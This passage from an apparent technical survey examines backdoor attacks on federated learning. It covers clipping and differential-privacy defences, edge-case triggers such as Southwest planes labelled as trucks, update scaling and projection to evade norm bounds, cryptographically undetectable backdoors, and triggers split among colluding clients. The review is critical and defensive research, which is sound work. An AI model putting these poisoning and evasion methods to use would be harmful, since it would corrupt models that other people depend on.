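Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the experiment with a different backdoor. Their attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of an image from black to white and labelled the image as a 0. Each of the 2,400 clients had 100 images. Each round included 24 clients, one of which was compromised. Training ran for 300 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

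The handwritten-digit experiments also tested two forms of differential privacy, a technique that adds enough noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person's data. In the local form, each client adds noise during its training. In the central form, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their average. The parameter ε measures how much information may leak, so a smaller ε requires more noise.

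| Defence | ASR (%) | Main accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 |
| Clipping at 5 | 37 | about 90 |
| Clipping at 5, weak noise | 16 | about 90 |
| Clipping at 3 | 7 | about 90 |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47 | 82 |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 3 | 10 | 62 or 69 |
| Central differential privacy, ε = 8 | 38 | 83 |
| Central differential privacy, ε = 3 | 6 | 78 |

The paper gives two different figures for main-task accuracy under local differential privacy at ε = 3, both more than 20 percentage points below the accuracy with clipping.

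Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping or weak noise, but their digit results support this only for the looser clipping bound. Clipping at 3 came within one percentage point of the lowest attack success rate in the table, with main-task accuracy about 12 points higher. If the aim is only to stop the backdoor, a well-chosen clipping bound is the better option here.

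Another weakness of local differential privacy is that a compromised client can leave out the noise. Naseri and colleagues let the attackers do this in a second experiment, in which every digit client took part in every round. The ASR rose instead of falling, because the noise had weakened only the honest clients' training.

Clipping worked less well on text than on images. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted red cars labelled as cats, a bound of 10 cut the ASR from 90 to 26 per cent. On a word predictor trained on Reddit comments, the same bound cut the ASR for the sentence "people in London are aggressive" only from 83 to 62 per cent, and adding noise lowered it to 57. A tighter bound might have worked better, but it would also have clipped more updates from honest clients.

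### Choosing the bound

Honest updates shrink as the model converges, so a fixed clipping bound gives the attacker a growing advantage over honest clients. A bound that works early in training may therefore be too loose later. A bound that is too tight slows training, because the server also scales down most of the honest updates.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the bound during training. Each client reports the length of its update, and the server sets the bound at 1.5 times the median. Compromised clients can lie about their lengths, but they cannot push the median outside the range of honest values while they are a minority in the round. On handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, the bound varied between 0.24 and 0.86. Sun and colleagues had found a much higher bound of 3 sufficient, but the two groups used different networks, so their update lengths are not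 directly comparable. The moving bound stopped the attacks on common inputs without slowing training on the main task.

### Why weak noise gives no useful privacy

The combination of clipping and a little noise is often called weak differential privacy, because it uses the same operations as the central form. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record (or, in the central form, one client) and any set S of possible results,

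P[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, adding one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1. At ε = 3, the factor is about 20.

Every round of training releases more information, and under the simplest rule the values of ε add up. If the noise gave ε = 1 in each round, the total after 300 rounds would be 300, and the permitted factor would be about 10¹³⁰. A limit that large excludes almost nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. More careful accounting gives a lower total, which central differential privacy uses to choose the noise and to stop training when the total reaches a set limit. Sun and colleagues did neither. They chose the noise by checking that it weakened the backdoor, and they state that privacy was not their goal.

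Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee because it adds no randomness. With either clipping alone or weak noise, the server also receives the original updates. Naseri and colleagues confirmed by experiment that neither prevented attacks that infer facts about the training data.

Even a real privacy guarantee does little to rule out backdoors. With ε = 3, one client could still raise the probability of a given outcome from 4 to 80 per cent. Naseri and colleagues measured a low ASR at this setting, but the guarantee does not imply that result.

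### A certificate for small triggers

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses clipping and noise to prove something about the backdoor itself. After averaging the updates, the server clips the global model's full weight vector to a maximum length ρ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model. Each copy classifies the input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

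For some inputs, the method also certifies that the answer would have been the same if nobody had poisoned the training. The guarantee comes from comparing two hypothetical training runs, one with the backdoor and one without. Adding noise makes the resulting models harder to tell apart. If the models are close enough and the vote is clear enough, the same answer must win in both runs.

The certificate holds for triggers up to a certain size, where size means the length of the change that the trigger makes to a training example. With one compromised client, the largest permitted size is approximately

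radius = σ / (L · s) · √(−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) / 2)

Here p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's. L is an upper limit on how quickly the training gradient changes as the data change. The attack's strength, s, is the product of the compromised client's weight in the average, its scaling factor, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that it poisons.

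Xie and colleagues plot their radii without listing them, but their settings allow a sample calculation. On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, they used 20 clients, a scaling factor of 10, 30 training steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and 5 per cent poisoned examples, which gives s = 0.00075. With σ = 0.01, L ≈ 4.12 and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the radius is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers turning one black pixel white, a change of length 1, but not turning two white, a change of length 1.41. The trigger in the experiments was much fainter, with a length of 0.1. An attacker who scaled its update by 100 instead of 10 would reduce the radius to 0.13.

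The proof also assumes that all compromised clients attack only once, in the same round, and that every later round is clean. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to repeated attacks by treating each one in turn. In theory, the radius grows without limit as more clean rounds follow the attack. In the example above, however, ρ is 300 times σ, and at that ratio additional rounds make practically no difference.

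Two other assumptions matter more in practice. The first is that the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys in which training can end up. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, so the experiments use logistic regression, a much simpler model. The second is in the experiments, which calculate L for changes to the image alone and leave out the effect of the false label, although the attacks the method is meant to stop depend on false labels. CRFL showed that a certificate is possible, but its certificate does not cover the networks and attacks in the other experiments described here.

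### Clipping updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides the length of each update from the server, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had considered an advantage for the attacker. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs as a solution, which are cryptographic proofs that a hidden number lies between two limits.

Lycklama and colleagues built a working system, RoFL, on this idea. The client sends a commitment to each number in its update, which hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add up the commitments to obtain the total without opening them. The client also proves that every number is small enough. To prove that the length of the whole update is below M, it commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is below M².

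The limit on individual numbers is needed because the arithmetic wraps around, as in the masking example above. If the protocol counted modulo 100, a client could submit the value 10, and its square would count as 0.

These proofs require much more computation and communication. For a model with 262,000 weights, a client with 16 virtual processors needed 157 seconds to prove its update's length, and one with two processors needed 514 seconds. The client sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection. When Lycklama and colleagues trained an image classifier of similar size with 48 clients, secure aggregation alone took 21 seconds per round, and they estimated 2,250 seconds with the full proofs. Compressing the updates reduced this to 208 seconds but lowered accuracy from 85 to 82 per cent.

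Later systems reduce the computation in different ways. In *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the server picks random directions and the client proves how far its update extends along each one, instead of giving a separate proof for every weight. Together, these distances give a good estimate of the update's length. This made the client's work up to 53 times faster than in RoFL. The check is probabilistic, so an update slightly over the limit may pass, but the chance falls as the excess grows.

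In RoFL, one dishonest client can also force the server to abandon a round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a protocol that removes such clients and still finishes the aggregation in three exchanges of messages. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 seconds for the best earlier protocol of this kind. Each client's computation took about 1 second for 1,000 weights and 15 seconds for 16,000. If the time kept growing in proportion, each client would need about two and a half hours per round for the 10-million-weight word predictor of Naseri and colleagues. Ma and colleagues say that their system is for small models and that very large ones are out of scope.

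Using two servers is much faster. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) sends the encrypted updates to one server and the keys to another, which passes on only the sum of the keys. A client needed 0.79 seconds for 262,000 weights. Privacy then depends on the two servers not working together, which Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to arrange. The faster proof is also less exact, because a client can exceed the stated length limit by some factor without failing the check. This matters for a defence against backdoors, because raising the bound from 3 to 5 in the digit experiment of Naseri and colleagues increased the ASR from 7 to 37 per cent.

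Errors in the proofs themselves are another risk. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou found that a competing system, LZKSA, neither reliably rejects false claims nor keeps the client's data hidden. Five months later, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) still used LZKSA to check clients' updates.

Secure aggregation and clipping are therefore compatible, and the objection from 2018 no longer holds in principle. With a single server, though, the overhead still limits the combination to fairly small models. Rules that compare updates with one another, such as Krum, are harder to combine with secure aggregation. They would require general-purpose cryptography, whose overhead Lycklama and colleagues consider prohibitive.

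### Length and direction

Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. With 30 clients and a bound of 3, a compromised client can move the global model by at most 0.1 in one round, in any direction it chooses. If it takes part in ten rounds and moves the model the full 0.1 in the same direction each time, its contributions add up to a distance of 1. Clipping doesn't stop this accumulation, which is offset only to the extent that honest clients' updates move the model back.

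Clipping can block backdoors that target common inputs when few clients are compromised. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one compromised client in every round, using an attack that predicts how honest training will change the model. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, or to label green cars as birds. Without clipping, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95 per cent for the digits and 80 per cent for the cars. With the clipping bound at 1.5 times the median, it stayed below 10 per cent in both tasks. The defence failed when more clients were compromised, with the ASR passing 50 per cent at 8 out of 30 clients in a round for the digits and 20 out of 40 for the cars.

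At that point the attacker no longer gained much from manipulating its updates. Clients that trained on mislabelled data but otherwise followed the protocol reached at least 60 per cent of the attack success rate achieved by manipulating updates. Their updates are of ordinary size, so a bound on update length cannot exclude them without also excluding honest clients.

When the attacker chose inputs that honest clients rarely hold, such as 7s written in a European style, a single compromised client reached an ASR of 50 per cent after 75 rounds under the same bound. Lycklama and colleagues consider this less of a danger in large deployments, because an attacker would have to control more than 1 per cent of all clients to be selected that consistently.

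## Rare inputs as triggers: edge-case backdoors and the limits of detection

Honest training tends to remove a backdoor when honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of its trigger. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore used triggers that almost no honest client holds, such as photographs of one airline's planes. With these edge-case backdoors, a compromised client could succeed against plain averaging and norm clipping just by mislabelling its own data, an approach that had mostly failed in the 2018 experiments. The paper also presents three theoretical results as evidence that such backdoors are hard to avoid or detect. Later tests support much of the experimental claim, but the theoretical results are too weak to fully support the paper's conclusions from them.

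### What makes an input an edge case

A set of labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a p-edge-case set if P(xᵢ) ≤ p for every input in it, where P is the distribution of ordinary inputs and p is small but greater than zero. The attacker may choose any labels. Wang and colleagues leave out inputs of probability zero because a defender can more easily recognise data from outside the distribution.

In practice, an input is an edge case if similar inputs are rare. Taken literally, the definition would cover almost every input, because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images and even a typical photograph of a cat has a minute probability. The paper uses a trained network to estimate how common similar inputs are. The attacker passes ordinary images through the network, records the outputs of its second-to-last layer and fits a mixture of bell curves to them, one for each class. Candidates in regions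 where the fitted density is low count as edge cases. By this measure, digits from old Swedish church records were far less likely than digits from the standard MNIST set.

One reviewer, in the reviews NeurIPS published with *Attack of the Tails* (2020), objected that images from any unrelated dataset would also score low. That is true, but a digit recogniser ought to read a Swedish 7, while nobody expects it to handle photographs of frogs. The same reviewer asked how edge cases differ from the semantic backdoors of 2018, such as cars with racing stripes. Both use natural features and differ only in degree, since edge cases have to be rare.

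Rarity protects the backdoor in two ways. Test sets contain few or no trigger inputs, so main accuracy hardly changes. Honest clients also do little to remove the backdoor. Each client trains to reduce the error on its own examples, and if none resembles the trigger, that training doesn't reward the correct answer for it. Honest updates can still weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect of training on other examples.

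### Three versions of the attack

In every version of the attack, the compromised client trains on a mixture of mislabelled edge cases and correctly labelled ordinary examples. In the simplest version, which the paper calls black-box, the client otherwise trains as honest clients do, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

The second version uses projected gradient descent to keep the model within a distance δ of the global model. Sun and colleagues had recommended this method as a stronger test of clipping. Projecting the model back after every tenth training step worked better than after every step. The attacker sets δ to a guess at the longest update that the server will accept. Against norm clipping on CIFAR-10, both δ and the server's limit were 2. For Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, Wang and colleagues had to use a smaller δ, which they also reduced by 0.2 per cent per round, so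 that after 500 rounds it was 37 per cent of its starting value.

The third version adds model replacement. The client trains within a much smaller ball, then multiplies its update by n_S / nᵢ, the number of examples held by all selected clients divided by the number it holds itself. On CIFAR-10, the ball used against the clipping defense had a radius of 0.1, so with ten clients holding equal numbers of examples, the scaled update had a length of at most 1, well within the server's limit.

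### Southwest planes labelled as trucks

Wang and colleagues tried the attack on five tasks.

| Data | Clients (per round) | Trigger | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | people in traditional Cretan dress | a randomly chosen class |
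| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 (100) | sentences about Athens | a word such as "rude" |

The appendix gives 10 clients per round for Reddit instead of 100.

The attack reportedly works when 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients are compromised. On CIFAR-10 that is one or two clients out of 200, and if two are compromised, one of them takes part in about every tenth round. In a network of ten million phones, 0.5 per cent would be 50,000 phones. Most of the other tests had one compromised client take part every ten rounds. Longer gaps, up to 100 rounds, slowed the attack, but the backdoor still gradually entered the model if training went on long enough.

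The backdoor was also weak when edge cases made up too little of the client's data, and the paper recommends more than half. Its own digit attack used slightly less, with 66 mislabelled 7s among 166 images. The main text reports that using only edge cases also weakens the attack. The appendix reports the opposite for CIFAR-10, but adds that the resulting update is longer and so easier to reject.

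Wang and colleagues then gave some honest clients correctly labelled edge cases. When the attacker held half of the edge cases and about 2 per cent of honest clients held the rest, the backdoor was weaker but still fairly strong. On CIFAR-10, 2 per cent is four clients, so one of them would take part about every five rounds, twice as often as the attacker. The attack weakened further when honest clients held 90 per cent of the edge cases.

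They also tested Bagdasaryan and colleagues' suggestion that large networks have spare capacity for a second task. Doubling the width of the image network's layers made the backdoor easier to insert, and halving it made it harder. The sentiment model showed the same pattern. Shrinking the model is therefore a possible defence, but smaller networks were also worse at their main task.

Some of the test sets are weak. The Southwest images came from 245 photographs, and rotating the 49 set aside for testing gave 196 test images. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) later used a test set of the same size. If the four rotations of a photograph mostly succeed or fail together, an ASR near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For Reddit, the test used the same sentences as the attacker's training data, so it measured memorisation.

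### Clipping, noise and Krum

The defence tests used the CIFAR-10, digit and tweet datasets, with one compromised client every ten rounds. Both projected versions of the attack evaded every defence tested once their projection radius was tuned to that defence. Krum helped the attacks, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had warned it could.

The attack that only poisons data does not limit the length of its update. Clipping and RFA slowed this attack but did not stop it. Krum and Multi-Krum both blocked it on CIFAR-10, but only Krum blocked it on the tweets. Sun and colleagues stopped a backdoor on ordinary 7s with a clipping bound of 3, even though a compromised client took part in every round. In the edge-case experiments, a bound of 2 failed against Swedish 7s with only one attack every ten rounds. The two groups may have used different networks, but the contrast fits the idea that the rarity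 of the inputs matters more than how often the attacker takes part.

Adding enough noise to the global model did suppress the backdoor, but at a cost to main accuracy.

Wang and colleagues present most of these results as graphs. Dao and colleagues later gave exact figures for the data-poisoning version in the BackFed benchmark.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) | Handwritten characters: ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) |
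|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| Norm clipping | 46.8 | 0 | 93.8 | 184 |
| Krum | 32.5 | 0 | 96.5 | 132 |
| Multi-Krum | 35.4 | not given | not given | not given |

The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Clipping made almost no difference on either dataset, as the 2020 paper had found. Multi-Krum helped on CIFAR-10, though less than the benchmark's text suggests. The ASR is below 20 per cent in the text but 35.4 per cent in the table. The server in that test was also given the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

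The result under plain averaging is harder to reconcile with the original claim. BackFed's attacker controlled 10 per cent of the clients, at least ten times the share that *Attack of the Tails* describes as sufficient, yet on CIFAR-10 the ASR never exceeded 50.5 per cent. One possible reason is that only 20 of every 64 training examples were poisoned, well below the recommended half. The benchmark also used a different image network. Dao and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the dataset.

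They also conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed pixel patterns. The handwriting results support this, with the edge-case backdoor lasting 198 rounds under FedAvg and the pixel pattern 48. On CIFAR-10 the pixel pattern lasted 263 rounds and the edge-case backdoor zero, but that zero is little evidence of forgetting, because the edge-case backdoor's ASR was already below the 50 per cent threshold when the attack ended.

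A natural trigger doesn't have to be rare, either. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces, and trained the global model to misclassify hair colour whenever sunglasses were present. The attack had high success rates against averaging, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and two newer filters. However, it assumed that perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of clients were compromised, and it used a special training objective to keep their updates close to honest ones. Rare triggers seem to let an attacker use fewer compromised clients and a simpler method.

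### Honest clients with unusual data

Krum cannot check whether the labels behind an update are correct, so an honest client with many photos of Southwest planes can look as suspicious as an attacker who labels them as trucks.

Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these eleven clients. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but mainly when several of the honest clients took part in the same round.

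In a second experiment, 91 honest clients and one attacker took part in every round. The honest clients each had a random share of CIFAR-10, about 550 images, and one of them also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both this client and the attacker, which kept the backdoor out but left the global model unable to recognise the WOW planes. Fairness here is the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, so a model that is 40 per cent accurate for one client and 80 per cent for another scores 0.5. The score was lower with Krum than with no defence.

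Krum keeps only one update per round, which exaggerates the problem. Even if it chose at random among 92 clients, any given client would have a 58 per cent chance of never being chosen in the 50 rounds. Most clients lose little by this because others hold similar data, but no other client could supply what the model needed from the client with the WOW planes.

Noise had a similar effect. As Wang and colleagues increased it, accuracy fell further on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's own planes or the whole test set. The people an edge-case backdoor harms, such as those with unusual handwriting or dress, are therefore also the most likely to be harmed by the defence. Tests of defences can easily miss this harm. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all evaluations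 use only backdoored models and do not report how often a method raises a false alarm on a clean one.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

The first theoretical result in *Attack of the Tails* shows that, under certain conditions, a network vulnerable to adversarial examples can also be backdoored. It concerns a fully connected network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the theorem assumes that no matrix can make a vector longer. Suppose each trigger image can be altered, by a change of length less than ε, so that the clean network gives it the attacker's label. Then, under one further condition, the attacker can get the same labels for the unaltered images by changing the weights of a single layer.

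To see why, let W be that layer's weights and x the vector that reaches it when the network processes an image. Let e be the difference that the adversarial change makes to x. The attacker looks for new weights W′ such that

W′x = Wx for every ordinary example

W′x = W(x + e) for every trigger example

The later layers then receive the same values as before for ordinary images. For trigger images, they receive what the adversarial versions would have produced, so they output the attacker's label. Writing Δ for W′ − W turns the two conditions into Δx = 0 and Δx = We. These are linear equations, and they have a solution if the vectors x of all the examples are linearly independent, which is the further condition. The smallest solution satisfies

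‖Δ‖ ≤ ε · √k / ρ

where k is the number of trigger examples and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the vectors x. It is close to zero when one of these vectors is almost a combination of others. With ε = 0.5, k = 100 and ρ = 5, the weights change by at most 1. The paper states the bound for the matrix norm, but the same proof also bounds the ordinary length that a clipping server measures.

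The size of the weight change Δ also has a lower bound. Subtracting the two conditions for a trigger example x and an ordinary example x′ gives Δ(x − x′) = We, so ‖Δ‖ must be at least ‖We‖ / ‖x − x′‖. If the network represents the two examples almost identically, only a large change in the weights can separate them, which favours triggers that differ from ordinary data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, a problem that was unsolved in 2020. The independence condition weakens this conclusion. Vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least as many entries as there are vectors, so the layer must be at least as wide as the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the last layer of the paper's image network takes in only 512 values. A NeurIPS reviewer also doubted the condition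 because neural network activations tend to be highly correlated.

When the condition holds, it guarantees that the equations have a solution, even if the attacker replaces W(x + e) with the values that any image of the target class produces at that layer. Nearby adversarial examples only keep the change to the weights small. The theorem also covers a fixed list of examples, so it does not guarantee that a new photograph of a Southwest plane would trigger the backdoor. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a compromised client could move the global model to them unnoticed.

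### Two arguments that detection is hard

The second result treats detection as deciding whether the trained network f differs anywhere from a function g that gives the correct output for every input. The defender has both f and g. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

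The proof turns the clauses into a network. Each variable becomes an input v between 0 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(2v − 1), which is 1 when v = 1 and stands for "true". Another computes ReLU(1 − 2v), which is 1 when v = 0 and stands for "false". For each clause, the network adds up the three relevant units and caps the sum at 1. With m clauses of values c₁ to cₘ, the output is

f = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ − m + 1)

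If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, the output is 1. Conversely, if the output is positive for some input, rounding each input value to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. The clause values are then whole numbers, and the output can be positive only if they all equal 1, so the clauses have a solution. If g is zero everywhere, f therefore differs from g exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

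The proof shows that some networks are hard to check in the worst case, but these were built to encode logic puzzles, and it does not show that a backdoor attack would produce one. Comparing f with g is also a poor model of the server's task. A server that had g would not need to train f. Every real classifier makes some mistakes, so even a clean model would differ from g, and finding a difference would not reveal an attack.

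The third result is that a search guided by gradients is unlikely to find a backdoor that occupies a tiny region. The proof compares two single-unit networks whose inputs have n entries, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1:

f(x) = max(mean(x) − 1, 0) and g(x) = max(mean(x) − ½, 0)

The first function is zero for every input, and the second is positive only where the mean exceeds ½. Elsewhere both have zero value and zero gradient, so a search that starts there has no information about where they differ. The mean of uniform numbers is as likely to be above ½ as below it, so the region where the mean is at least ½ has a probability of ½, not at most e^(−n/2) as stated in the paper.

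Raising g's threshold from ½ to ¾ fixes the argument. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average is far from its expected value, then gives a probability of at most e^(−n/8). For an image of 784 pixels, that is less than 1 in 10⁴².

Even the corrected version proves only that such a pair of functions exists. Uniformly random pixels look like static, and every photograph lies in a region of tiny probability under that distribution. Unlike these two functions, a trained classifier is not flat outside the trigger region, so its gradients may contain information that theirs lack.

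### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Later work replaced worst-case hardness with stronger assumptions from cryptography, that certain problems are hard even for randomly generated instances. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

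Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The firm adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component takes over the output. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The guarantee is for testers who query the model, and somebody who inspects the weights might notice the extra component.

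A second construction also resists inspection, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The firm follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to other models, using a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

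*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to standard image classifiers with many layers. The attacker makes a small, structured change to the final layers of a trained model and hides it under random noise. Distinguishing this model from one with the noise alone is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few of many noisy variables. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

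These attackers all control the finished model, whereas a compromised client controls only one update among many. The server knows the model the client started from, so it could notice an update that looks like random noise, which honest training does not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that backdoors made by poisoning data, as in the simplest edge-case attack, would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The cryptographic results rule out a general test for backdoors in a finished model, but they do not show that edge-case updates can escape detection by a server.

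Pichler and colleagues studied poisoned data directly and found a similar limit using only statistical arguments. They proved that no detector works against every combination of clean data and backdoor unless the training set is enormous. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the required number of examples would have roughly 3,700 digits, unless clean and backdoored examples never overlap. A detector must therefore assume something about the attack. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

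### Checking the input, or removing the backdoor unseen

A defender might do better by waiting for a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a defender who has the full model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender can draw random inputs, label them with the model and learn a new function from them. If the backdoor affects only a tiny share of inputs, the samples will probably contain none of them, and the new function will predict the output the model would give without the backdoor. A mismatch with the model's actual output then exposes the trigger. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes errors less likely.

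In this setting, the defender benefits when altered inputs are rare. With unlimited computing power, the defence works if the share of altered inputs is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. With realistic computing power, the defence works for any class that can be learned efficiently, but it fails for general programs if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

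The result depends on the trigger being drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily. An edge-case attacker chooses inputs that random samples are unlikely to resemble. The fresh function would have to extrapolate far from its data, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of a backdoor.

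Other methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which works if the trigger is a small change to an otherwise normal input. This averaging offers little protection against an edge-case backdoor, since slightly altered photographs of a Southwest plane still show a Southwest plane. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably remove or limit even undetectable backdoors using only the model's answers. These methods require the correct labels to follow a suitably simple mathematical pattern. One cleans the whole model, while others correct the answer for a single input more efficiently.

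## A trigger split among several clients: the distributed backdoor attack

An attacker who controls several clients can divide the trigger among them, so that each client teaches the global model only one part. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) reported in *DBA* that this distributed backdoor attack (DBA) was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by one client with the whole trigger. Later tests support only part of that claim. Most of the advantage came from having four compromised clients instead of one, and from schedules that guaranteed that all four took part.

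### Cutting up the pattern

On CIFAR-10, the full trigger is four white bars in the top left corner of the image, arranged two by two. Each bar is six pixels wide and one pixel high, with three-pixel gaps between bars. Each of the four compromised clients gets one bar, stamps it on 5 of the 64 images in every training batch, labels those images as birds, and trains normally on the other 59. No client trains on an image with all four bars, but the attacker uses all four to set off the backdoor in the finished model.

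The method also works on tables of numbers. In a dataset of 1.8 million loans, each client held the loans from one US state. Three compromised clients each set two of the 91 features, such as the number of bankruptcies on record, slightly above their highest values in the data. The full trigger was all six altered features together.

### Why the model responds to the whole pattern

A classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Each compromised client's training raises the target label's score when that client's bar is present. After averaging, the new global model has a weakened association between each bar and the target label.

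Suppose a picture of a 4 scores five points higher for "4" than for the target label, "2", and each bar adds two points to "2". One bar isn't enough to change the answer, but four bars add eight points, so the model answers "2". Real networks don't add scores this neatly, but in the digits that Xie and colleagues show, no single bar changed the model's reading of a handwritten 4, while all four together changed it to a 2.

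If each bar added six points instead, any one of them would work alone, which seems closer to the usual case. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested every combination of pieces on 60 models that had been attacked with split triggers. Where the backdoor had taken hold, the best single piece had a median of 86 per cent of the full trigger's attack success rate (ASR), compared with 19 per cent for models attacked with the whole trigger. The attack mostly plants several backdoors that reinforce one another, and none of the 60 models fitted Dao and colleagues' description of a distributed backdoor as one that activates only when all the necessary fragments are present.

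### The results of 2020

Xie and colleagues used the loan data and three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ten clients took part in each round, and the attack followed one of two schedules.

In the repeated attack, every compromised client took part in every round. The distributed attack therefore supplied four of the ten updates in each round on the image tasks, while the central attack, in which one client used the whole trigger, supplied one. The distributed attack had the higher attack success rate on all four datasets.

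In the staged attack, each compromised client took part once and multiplied its update by 100. On MNIST, the four clients acted in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the central attacker acted only in round 18. Both attacks worked at first, but fifty rounds later the ASR was 89 per cent for the distributed attack and 21 per cent for the central one.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because both attacks used about the same total number of trigger pixels. But each poisoned image in the distributed attack carries only a quarter of the pattern, so that attack used about four times as many poisoned images, delivered in four updates instead of one.

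In an appendix, Xie and colleagues partly correct for this by letting the central attacker act as often as the distributed clients, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. The distributed attack then did better on the loan data and MNIST, and the central attack did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they instead reduced the size of the central attacker's dataset, the distributed backdoor lasted longer on all three image tasks. They object that it is not entirely fair either to let one client attack several times while each distributed client attacks once.

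### What each update gains in concealment

A client that teaches the model one bar should have to change it less than a client that teaches all four. Xie and colleagues tested this under RFA, which gives less weight to updates far from the geometric median. On MNIST, the distributed clients' updates lay 1.0 to 1.5 from the median on average, while the central attacker's lay 2.6 from it. Some of this difference may come from the number of malicious updates, since four out of ten also pull the median towards themselves. On Tiny-ImageNet, the central attack failed for at least 80 rounds under RFA, while the distributed one succeeded.

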